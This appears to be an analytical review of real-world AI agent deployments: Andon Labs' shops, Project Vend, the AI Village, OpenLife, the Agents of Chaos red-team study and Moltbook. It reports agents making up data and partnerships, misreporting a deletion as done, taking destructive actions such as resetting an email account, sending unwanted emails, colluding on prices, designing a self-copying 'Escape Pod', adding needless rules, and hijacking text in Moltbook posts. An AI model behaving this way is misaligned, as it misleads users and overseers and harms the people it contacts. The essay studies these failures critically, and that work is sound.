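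Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A simpler explanation is that insurance fraud is more obviously a crime than driving a hard bargain. Controlled studies of whether models recognise when they are being tested offer better evidence than the agents' unprompted remarks.

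### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the real shop, a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them immediately tried to make it misbehave.

The shop had less contact with the outside world than it appeared to. Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so a crime report like the one the simulated Sonnet agent sent to the FBI would not have reached the agency.

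Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to help with harmful ones, but it lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many cubes at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it made up.

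Customers also easily talked Claudius into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This resembles the memory failure that Nachkov and colleagues found, although Claudius may have remembered its plan and given in to the next request. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to please.

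### The agent that took itself for a human

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an employee of the company pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

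The next morning, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes record a meeting, also invented, at which security staff said that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. It passed on this explanation and went back to work.

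Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The prompt gave Claudius a name and a "home office" and called it the owner of the machine, which might suggest a person. But the prompt also stated that Claudius was "a digital agent". Claudius had also been told some false things, including that it was using email when it was using Slack. These details may have contributed, but they had been there all along, so they cannot explain why the confusion began that day.

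### Newer models and more rules

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the business later expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks became rare. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5, and it now had customer records, a web browser, reminders and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Nobody can tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic made most of them to a single working business and the employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

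Another change was the addition of a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and their business talk turned into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this with the spiritual bliss it had found in conversations between copies of Claude. Its employees were not trying to reproduce that experiment, so the pattern can evidently appear in a working business too. Firmer prompts eventually stopped it.

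Claudius remained gullible. When employees voted on a name for the manager, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

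None of this did serious harm, largely because people stepped in. Claudius also could not pay for purchases itself, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

### Radio stations, a café and a boutique

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and similar businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It has since had agents run businesses that serve the general public. In April 2026, it opened a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease.

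The company also gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with $20 to spend and instructions to develop a radio personality and make a profit. Each agent controlled its station's music, programmes, money and contact with listeners. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the four stations earned only a few hundred dollars in total over about six months. Gemini found the only real sponsor, which paid $45. Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

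An agent running on Gemini lost $6,000 managing a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The GPT model took over a business that was already running, so the replacement doesn't show that GPT is the better manager.

### What carried over from the simulation

| Behaviour | In the simulation | In the real businesses |
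|---|---|---|
| Escalating an imagined problem | An agent reported the daily fee to the FBI | Claudius wrote to security about its identity |
| Trying to quit | An agent declared its business closed | Claude tried to leave its radio station |
| Pricing too low | GPT-4o mini sold many items for too little | Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible in the first version | Discounts, free goods and a dubious election |
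| Restocking too early | The usual start of a breakdown | Not reported in Project Vend |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Frequent in several 2026 models | Not reported in Project Vend, which had no rival agents |

The first Vending-Bench predicted that an agent could run a business competently for weeks and then lose track of the facts, but not what form this would take. In the simulation, the confusion usually started from a real error message, whereas Claudius's began with a person who did not exist. Claudius also recovered within about a day, while most of the simulated agents never did. People may have helped Claudius by questioning its claims, while the simulated agents got only an automatic instruction to continue.

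Claudius's most expensive weakness was its eagerness to please, which the simulation could not have revealed because it used a formula in place of customers. Even more realistic simulated customers might not have suggested renaming the chief executive or trading onion contracts. Anthropic cites the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running a real shop.

The early restocking error came partly from the simulation's clock, and the daily fee continued endlessly because the simulation had no way to close the business. It is harder to tell whether the simulation also caused the price-fixing. Project Vend gave Claudius no rival agents to collude with, so we can't infer anything from the absence of price-fixing there about what the same agent would do in a competitive market.

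Agents' apparent ruthlessness in simulations and generosity in real shops may have more to do with the model than with the setting. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in the real shop, while the reports of cartels and lies from simulations begin with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 was used in both settings, and in the simulation it turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more". Andon Labs finds similar reasoning in other models from before Opus 4.6. However, a few quoted remarks are weak evidence that the model explains the difference.

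The scaffolds and instructions differed too. The agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that they will be judged only on their final balance, while Anthropic told Claudius more loosely to make a profit. The main finding of the first simulation was that the same model could do well in one run and collapse in the next. Each real shop is a single run, so no one shop can show whether this also happens in the real world.

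A fairer comparison would use the same model, scaffold and starting point in both settings. ZenML describes an attempt by Andon Labs to get closer to this with "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. Researchers could then replay a difficult day many times and compare the results with what the agent did in the real shop. However, the simulated customers would need to be as inventive as Anthropic's employees, and the agent might still realise it was in a simulation.

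## Months on the open internet: the AI Village and OpenLife

Each agent in Andon Labs' businesses had one job, whereas agents in the AI Village have had a computer and a series of broad goals since April 2025. OpenLife, a smaller Japanese project, gave its agents no tasks but counted every call to the model against a budget. Both projects left agents on the real internet for months, where they and strangers could contact each other.

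### Computers, email and a shared chat

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, runs the Village. Each agent has its own Linux computer, email account and code-sharing account, and a place in a group chat. Most agents get a screenshot after each click or command, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember and start afresh. When the notes get too long, the agent rewrites them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent may be relying on a summary of a summary of something it did a year ago.

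*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the Village had hosted 19 models and set 16 goals by the end of 2025. Eleven agents were running at once, for four hours each weekday. By late August 2026 there were 27, each on a different model, and another 11 in a side Village where people can talk to them, according to the organisers' post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. The Village was still running in November 2026, when the agents' goal was to take a census of the world's AI agents.

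At first, anyone watching could post in the chat. Some viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, while others sent them on pointless errands. The organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025. Tekofsky dates this to a shop competition that ended in mid-July, and Binksmith dates it to August. Since then, staff have usually sent a message to start each goal and one to four more during the week.

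### A contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, claimed to have a contact list of 93 people. No such list existed, but the other agents went along with it, and Tekofsky estimates that the group wasted more than eight hours on it. The event eventually took place in a San Francisco park, with 23 people.

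When o3 could not find real data, it often wrote a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real. The Village's memory makes this mistake easy, because a note about 93 contacts looks the same whether or not anyone collected them. Once o3 mentioned the list in the chat, other agents could record it in their notes too. After months of similar episodes, the organisers removed o3 from the Village.

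The organisers later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. This count leaves out false claims that agents made without stating that intention, which Tekofsky also found, so it is a poor measure of how often the agents told people untrue things.

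### The agent that blamed its computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks of the shop competition convinced that faulty software had trapped it, when it kept clicking in the wrong place. It published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", and the organisers had to step in. Tekofsky suspects that Gemini's memory kept the problem going. It had recorded one interface error after another, so it treated the next misclick as another system fault. This is similar to the self-locking that Li found in simulated characters, except that Gemini's false belief was about its surroundings.

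Tekofsky reports that Gemini's complaints led other agents to doubt their computers. During a debating competition that September, the agents stopped debating to document supposed bugs, 48% of which they could not reproduce. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, written by two outside observers, also describes how these models' ways of engaging with the world can "infect" a group. But the other agents were struggling with the same kind of graphical interface, and some might have blamed the software anyway. Running the other agents without the shared chat would show how much of their suspicion came from Gemini.

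The organisers did run that test for another goal, in which agents competed to complete as many computer games as they could in a week. Agents announced which games they were winning, and others copied their choices and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without letting agents share information, each agent stayed with the first game it tried. This is much better evidence than the story of the bugs that agents influence each other, because the organisers changed the communication and the agents' behaviour changed as a result.

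An agent can also distort its own notes. In 2026 a newer model, Gemini 3.1, noticed that agents on social media for AIs were talking in circles and recorded which threads to avoid. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, found that when the agent later shortened its memory, this sensible reminder became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Someone who saw only the later version might have thought the agent had formed a strange belief for no reason.

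### Unwanted emails

In the autumn of 2025, the Village's goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. To promote their work, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as invented partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the rest were sent to addresses that did not exist.

The agents reached more people that Christmas, when their goal was to perform "random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both the email and Pike's reply. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the Village's own summary, which mentions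 hundreds of such emails to famous programmers. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also complained. The agents then began designing a system in which people could choose whether to receive kindness.

The organisers had asked for kindness but not for emails, and no viewer could have suggested them in the chat. The agents themselves interpreted kindness as thanking famous programmers, which may have been an easy choice for models that have read a great deal about programming and have an email account. Each email was polite and would have done little harm by itself, but the agents did harm by sending so many without considering whether anyone wanted them.

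That winter, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. By June 2026, agents also had to request approval before contacting people or posting on websites meant for people. Staff approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents do not need approval to reply to people who write to them or to contact other AIs. As Binksmith describes it, the system relies on agents obeying it. When staff refuse a request, the agent's prompt includes an instruction not to send the message, but its email account still works.

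The restrictions may have moved some of the activity elsewhere. On one blogging site for AI agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Some newer agents have become more cautious than the organisers asked them to be. Luna, an agent running on a version of GPT-5.6, filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, even though its goal at the time was to reach out to other AI agents.

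### What the agents did with free time

Between goals, the organisers sometimes let the agents do what they liked. AI Digest's timeline lists six such periods in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

| Start | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story together, then began planning an event for 100 people |
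| 19 June | Set up rotating leadership, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its password when asking for technical help |
| 16 July | Tried to fix their online shops, while o3 ran a role-playing game |
| 13 August | Built a project to collect environmental data, but spent two days unable to share the form |
| 25 August | Wrote a newsletter, played the puzzle game 2048 and documented supposed bugs |
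| 6 October | Made art, news digests and bots based on NASA material |

These agents had computers, the web and colleagues, and they mostly used them to make things, whereas many of Szeider's agents spent most of their time writing about their own nature. This fits the pattern in the earlier studies, where "free" agents worked with whatever was at hand. Recent work also influenced what these agents did. In July, for example, they kept working on the shops that had been their previous goal. Their free time was also short, since the messages announcing the four holidays said that another goal would begin soon.

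At least one idea from a free period seems to have become an official goal. The agents were already planning an event for 100 people when the organisers assigned them one. The imaginary contact list was therefore part of a project the agents had probably thought of themselves.

A longer record shows how repetitive an agent can become when its goal has no natural end. In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro's goal changed to writing a serial story. According to a model-written summary on AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, the agent had written more than 3,000 chapters by mid-October, and a Claude agent was correcting and publishing them. Gemini then started a poetry collection, which grew from 1,000 poems on 30 October to more than 4,400 by 6 November. The poems' themes included desserts, sauces and farm tools, and Gemini rewrote one poem at least 23 times.

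### A field site rather than an experiment

Tekofsky has compared the Village to anthropology in a real village, and she calls its events "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often or why. A single episode is enough to show, for example, that one agent's invention can take up a whole team's time. The project also produced behaviour that few researchers would have thought to script, such as thank-you emails to programmers.

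But many of the most interesting questions are about tendencies. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, an appeal for funding, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo hoped the project might find real examples of models knowingly breaking their own rules. One well-documented case would be enough to show that this happens. He also wanted to know whether agents with different long-term goals end up pursuing similar things, as people with different goals pursue money and status. To answer that, researchers would have to compare many runs, but the Village has only one main history.

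The charity fundraiser, which the organisers repeated in 2026, shows the difficulty. The original agents had raised $1,984, while the newer and more capable ones raised $510. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to declining interest among human viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025. People could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also did most of their promotion among other AIs. On day 371 of the Village, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported a total of $115 from three supporters. The new limits on contacting people may also have reduced donations, though Tekofsky does not mention this.

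Running the fundraiser again would not separate these causes, because the public has already seen it twice. In Bedau's terms, the donors are an external condition that the organisers cannot reset. Anthropologists cannot rerun events either, but they can study a second community for comparison.

A model's character is also hard to distinguish from one agent's history. Tekofsky describes Claude agents as prone to exaggerating their achievements, OpenAI agents as prone to ignoring their goals, and Gemini agents as quick to assume that systems are broken. She acknowledges that each model has only one agent in the Village, with one set of memories. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still reporting working features as "completely broken". This could be a lasting trait of the model or the result of 19 months of its own notes about broken software. Testing a copy of the model with an empty memory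 would help to settle the question.

In the Village's one comparison of this kind, the organisers ran a second agent on Claude Opus 4.5 with different software. They noticed no major difference in competence over four months, but the two agents differed socially. AI Digest counts how often an agent gives direction, subtracts how often it takes direction from others, and divides the result by the agent's hours in the Village. The original Opus 4.5 agent scored +0.3 and the second −0.2. The other 14 agents on the chart ranged from −0.7 to +1.0, but only the agent at +1.0 scored above +0.2. Two agents running the same model can therefore differ in whether they give direction more often than they take it, which is a reason to be careful about attributing an agent's social role to its model.

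Agents may not believe they are in the real world even when their actions have real consequences. Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 were more likely than earlier ones to assume they were in training or an evaluation. On the last day of the year, Gemini 3 Pro noted the date "in this simulation", although its computer was connected to the ordinary internet. An agent that believes this might treat the people it contacts as part of a test.

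Outside researchers can now check some of these stories, because the organisers have released more than a year of transcripts to them. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the transcripts. The organisers say they can examine only a fraction of what the agents do, and the episodes they write about are probably more dramatic than a typical week. Researchers could correct for that by counting how often each behaviour occurs, but the counts would not show what would have happened if an agent had worked alongside different agents or had a different history.

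### OpenLife and its budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when six agents spent about twelve weeks on the open internet, from late March to mid-June. The researchers come from artificial life, a field that tries to build systems with some of the properties of living things. Two of them, Masumori and Ikegami, had earlier put agents on a grid to see whether they would kill for food.

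Two of the agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another two, liv and ne, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called "me" used GPT-5.4, while nyx used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model on a local machine. The agents talked on the messaging service Discord, posted publicly on X and kept their own websites. The scaffold woke them at regular intervals, even when nobody had written to them.

Each agent also kept files describing who it was and how it should act. The agent could rewrite these files, and the scaffold put them into the prompt every time the agent woke. The same kind of loop led to self-locking in Li's simulated characters.

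Masumori and colleagues describe the budget as a metabolism. Each call to the model costs money, and an agent that runs out is supposed to die. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May the researchers kept them alive with a basic income of $15 a day. Agents in Emergence World, by contrast, did die when their energy ran out.

The budget did influence the agents' behaviour. Early on, the scaffold woke sami every five minutes, even overnight, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami chose its name and rewrote the file about itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues treat this as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can change how it describes itself. But the researchers had removed the threat before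 sami rewrote the file, and a model told that it wakes without memories might well write such a message anyway.

### Measuring spontaneous activity

Masumori and colleagues analysed about 10,500 Discord messages and report that the agents went from mostly reacting to others to mostly acting on their own initiative. They counted a message as a reaction if a person or another agent had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise.

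This measures how quiet the chat was before a message, not what caused the message. An answer that takes 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, as does a greeting from an agent that the scaffold has just woken. An unrelated idea counts as a reaction if someone else has just spoken.

The measure also depends on how busy the chat is. A day has 96 quarter-hours. If the others post n messages a day at random times, the chance that an agent's message follows 15 minutes of silence is roughly:

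spontaneous share = e^(−n/96)

If the others sent 200 messages a day, about 12% of an agent's messages would count as spontaneous, compared with about 59% if they sent 50 and the agent behaved in exactly the same way. Real conversations come in bursts, so the true numbers would differ, but a quieter chat still makes agents look more spontaneous. The total number of messages fell after the basic income began, which may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high.

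It cannot explain the steep rise in spontaneous activity before that, but a change to the prompt might. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. The prompt also told the agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power, and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and called the agent "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

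An agent that is no longer told to stay silent will probably talk more. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate emergence from the effects of this change, particularly since they made several others during the run. The increase in activity is therefore at least partly seeded, but the content could still be emergent, because they did not tell the agents when to speak or what to talk about.

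### Individuals and social roles

To test whether the agents became distinct individuals, the researchers converted what each wrote into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They used only turns that did not answer an incoming message. They then calculated a silhouette score, which for each text is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a text's average distance to other texts by the same agent, and b is its average distance to texts by the most similar other agent. A score near 1 means that an agent's texts form a separate cluster, while a score near 0 means that they overlap with another agent's. The average score was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level into June. In the Discord conversations it remained near zero because the agents sounded alike when they talked to one another.

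This is better evidence than the count of spontaneous messages, because the researchers controlled for the number of texts in each period. But the score depends heavily on subject matter. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, liv made animations from text characters, and sami wrote essays, so their texts would differ even if they had the same personality. Masumori and colleagues accept that the score shows different concerns and behaviour, not stable personalities.

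The agents also ran on four different models and joined at different times. Comparing sami with uro, or liv with ne, would be most informative because each pair shared a model. If two agents on the same model diverged, their histories would be the more likely cause. The published score combines all six agents, so it does not show whether either pair diverged.

The claim about social structure is weaker. The researchers counted who mentioned and replied to whom on Discord. They found that sami was addressed most often, liv addressed others most often, and nyx remained on the edge of the group. But in any group of six, someone has to be addressed most. The positions of sami and nyx may also reflect the setup, since sami was the first agent in the project and nyx ran on the smallest model. The researchers do not compare the network with a random one or with a second group, which would help show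 whether these roles are meaningful.

The agents' joint projects are more persuasive. In one, they tried to work out how to tell an autonomous agent from a person typing prompts into a model. sami proposed three kinds of proof: passing an authentication check without help, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod", which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that the agent's host machine had died. The researchers did not assign any of this. But they had deleted the prompt's clause prohibiting self-preservation and replication, and the new wording told the agents they were alive, so an interest in surviving is not surprising.

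### A five-dollar sale

On day 79, sami collected its essays in a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. Six days later a stranger bought it for $5, a third of one day's basic income. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own.

Unlike the researchers' other measures, a sale is easy to verify, and no one had told sami to write the book. But people had created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and built changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code under human supervision. The book's title also uses the project's term, "living AI". The researchers did not hide their aims, and several agents discussed them. The sale shows that an agent can earn money with this much support, but not that it can support itself.

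Masumori and colleagues defend the changes and the help as part of their method. They wanted to find out what an agent needs to survive on the internet, so they let their agents run into difficulties and then built what was missing. That is a reasonable way to develop a system, but it makes causes hard to identify because the agents, their software and the researchers' intentions were all changing at the same time.

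The open internet also exposed the agents to risks they would not have faced in a closed town. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Nothing serious followed, and the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape the project's limits. They warn that this does not guarantee safety, because people controlled the budgets, monitored the agents and could stop any of them.

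## Agents with real tools among people: a laboratory server and Moltbook

OpenClaw, the open-source platform behind OpenLife, lets a language model control a computer. In early 2026, OpenClaw agents also interacted with people in two other settings. On a laboratory server, researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six of them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January, 2.6 million agents registered within weeks. The laboratory logged what people told its agents, but outsiders could see only what the agents posted on Moltbook, and many assumed the ideas were the agents' own.

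### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is meant to be a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging services, a memory, a scheduler and tools, including the command line, which lets the agent install programs and run code. On a personal computer, the agent can reach all files, passwords and services by default.

As in OpenLife, the agent's character and memory are text files that it can edit. These files include its operating instructions, so a conversation with a stranger can change how the agent behaves later.

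By default, the scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes with a "heartbeat", which prompts it to work through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a short code that the software hides from the owner. The owner or the agent can also schedule a task for a particular time.

### Six agents on a laboratory server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers tried to make six such agents misbehave. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to a Discord server and its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the researchers' machines.

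The agents could run any command on these machines, and people other than the agents' owners could talk to them. OpenClaw's security guidelines advise against this setup because the program is designed for a single user. The results therefore apply to a risky way of running OpenClaw, though probably not a rare one.

The study's timeline runs from 2 to 22 February 2026. The evaluation lasted two weeks, and the researchers added one case afterwards. They first had the agents email members of the laboratory, then invited everyone to probe and "break" the agents.

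The agents were less independent than their software allowed. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents asked for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. They rarely scheduled tasks unless their owners asked them to. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages, and the instruction took several days to refine. Scheduled tasks often failed until an upgrade on 10 February. Before then, a person had usually restarted or triggered the actions that looked autonomous.

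### Three of the sixteen cases

The timeline sorts sixteen cases into three groups: eight harmful cases, four about the agents' community, and four in which the agents defended themselves. The abstract includes only eleven because the report classes the last five as failed attacks, though the timeline lists one of those five under community.

In the first harmful case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned in a public channel that there was a secret. She asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. The reset wiped Ash's own email software but left the message on the provider's server, where Ash's owner later found it. Ash nevertheless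 reported that the secret was gone.

This outcome came about because the researcher pressed Ash to delete the message, the people who set up Ash had not given it the right tool, and Ash proposed destroying the email setup to protect a password. The researcher seeded the wish to delete the message, but nobody had suggested Ash's solution, so it is a good candidate for emergent behaviour.

One of the community cases was more constructive. Doug had learned, with some human help, to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because the two machines had different software. Mira worked out what was missing and reported back, and Doug suggested other methods until one worked. The researchers had not asked for this troubleshooting. Sharing like this can also spread problems. In another community case, Ash, unprompted, sent a second agent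 a document that a researcher had tampered with.

The defensive case that is most plausibly emergent began when a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded both agents to check their emails, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the researcher was making the same requests of both of them to learn about their files. Mira agreed to refuse in future. Nobody had asked the agents to discuss the requests or agree on a policy. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have complied the next time.

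### Why the cases give no rates

The eight harmful cases and four defensive ones, like the episodes from the AI Village, show only what can happen. They can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because the researchers did not record every failed attempt. Several people tried one type of attack without success before somebody found a version that worked. In another case, the agent refused more than 14 variations of a request, which together count as a single case.

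The cases are not independent either. Ash appears in at least half of them, so a mistake in its setup or an odd note in its memory could have affected many results. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether Kimi or Claude is safer. Doug and Mira appear in two of the defensive cases, but they also carried out many commands for people other than their owners.

Case studies can still show how a failure develops, which a failure rate cannot. In the email case, the logs record each step from a promise of secrecy to a broken email account. A researcher could build a test around any of those steps, such as whether agents check that a deletion worked before reporting it as done, and run the test hundreds of times.

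The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, but the agents could still reach people through email and Moltbook. Ash published a post that named six researchers without their consent. After the two weeks, a researcher got Ash to email a false accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list and others, and recipients soon began asking about it. The damage was small, but the virtual machines could not have prevented it, because Ash was using channels it had been given.

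### Moltbook's religion and manifestos

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, but its rules allow only agents to post. Ning Li reports that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days. Posts announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crabs and moulting, with "63 Prophet seats" left to fill. Others declared humanity obsolete, debated whether agents were conscious or proposed a language that people could not read. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency associated with the site rose by 1,800%.

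Some reports of agent behaviour on Moltbook were misleading. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which exposed the access keys of about 1.5 million agents. The database also showed that those agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

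Agents that read Moltbook also put their owners at risk. Simula Research Laboratory found text designed to hijack agents in 2.6% of the content it examined, though that figure does not show how often the text worked. Many agents had access to their owners' computers, through which a hijacked agent could do far more damage than on Moltbook itself.

### Judging autonomy by posting rhythm

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li used irregular posting to detect human prompting, and measured it with the coefficient of variation:

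CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treats a score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as human-influenced. The data included 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents from the site's first fourteen days, but 82% of the agents had posted fewer than five times, too few to classify. Li classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

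Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had made the site famous. Moltbook went offline in its first week because of the security failure, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Li also measured how much each theme's share of the content fell after the restart, assuming that themes that depended on people would fall most.

| Theme | Posting rhythm of the first account | Fall after the restart |
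|---|---|---|
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Promotion of cryptocurrencies | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li's finding that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the first accounts. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

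The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret. References to "my human" fell more than references to Crustafarianism, yet Li attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with". A theme may also fade because it is no longer new, or because other content crowds it out. Promotional content rose from 20% to 28% of posts after the restart.

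### What else makes an agent irregular

The bigger problem is that an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several causes, including replies to other agents, limits on how often an account can use the site, and a laptop that someone has shut. An agent can also wake up on schedule and choose not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, its score is:

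CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. So the 15.3% may mostly be agents that post almost every time, and many of the accounts in between could be just as autonomous.

Interruptions can push the score above 1. An agent that made ten posts, four hours apart except for the 44-hour shutdown in the middle, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced, unless Li left the shutdown out of the calculation. A change in Moltbook's instructions could have a similar effect. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the instructed check-in interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check-in for a week under the old schedule and five days under the new one would score about 1.2.

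Li's results over shorter periods fit this criticism. In the three-day windows after the restart, the autonomous share was between 39% and 48%, far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. Li attributes the difference to irregularity that shows up over longer periods but not shorter ones. That may be true, but some of the irregularity could come from the website rather than from people.

Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted against which to check the method. The posting rhythms did not match promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the posts, or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li therefore relies on the shutdown as the main check. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as evidence that human-operated agents came back first.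 But elsewhere Li writes that autonomous agents resumed posting before the human operators returned.

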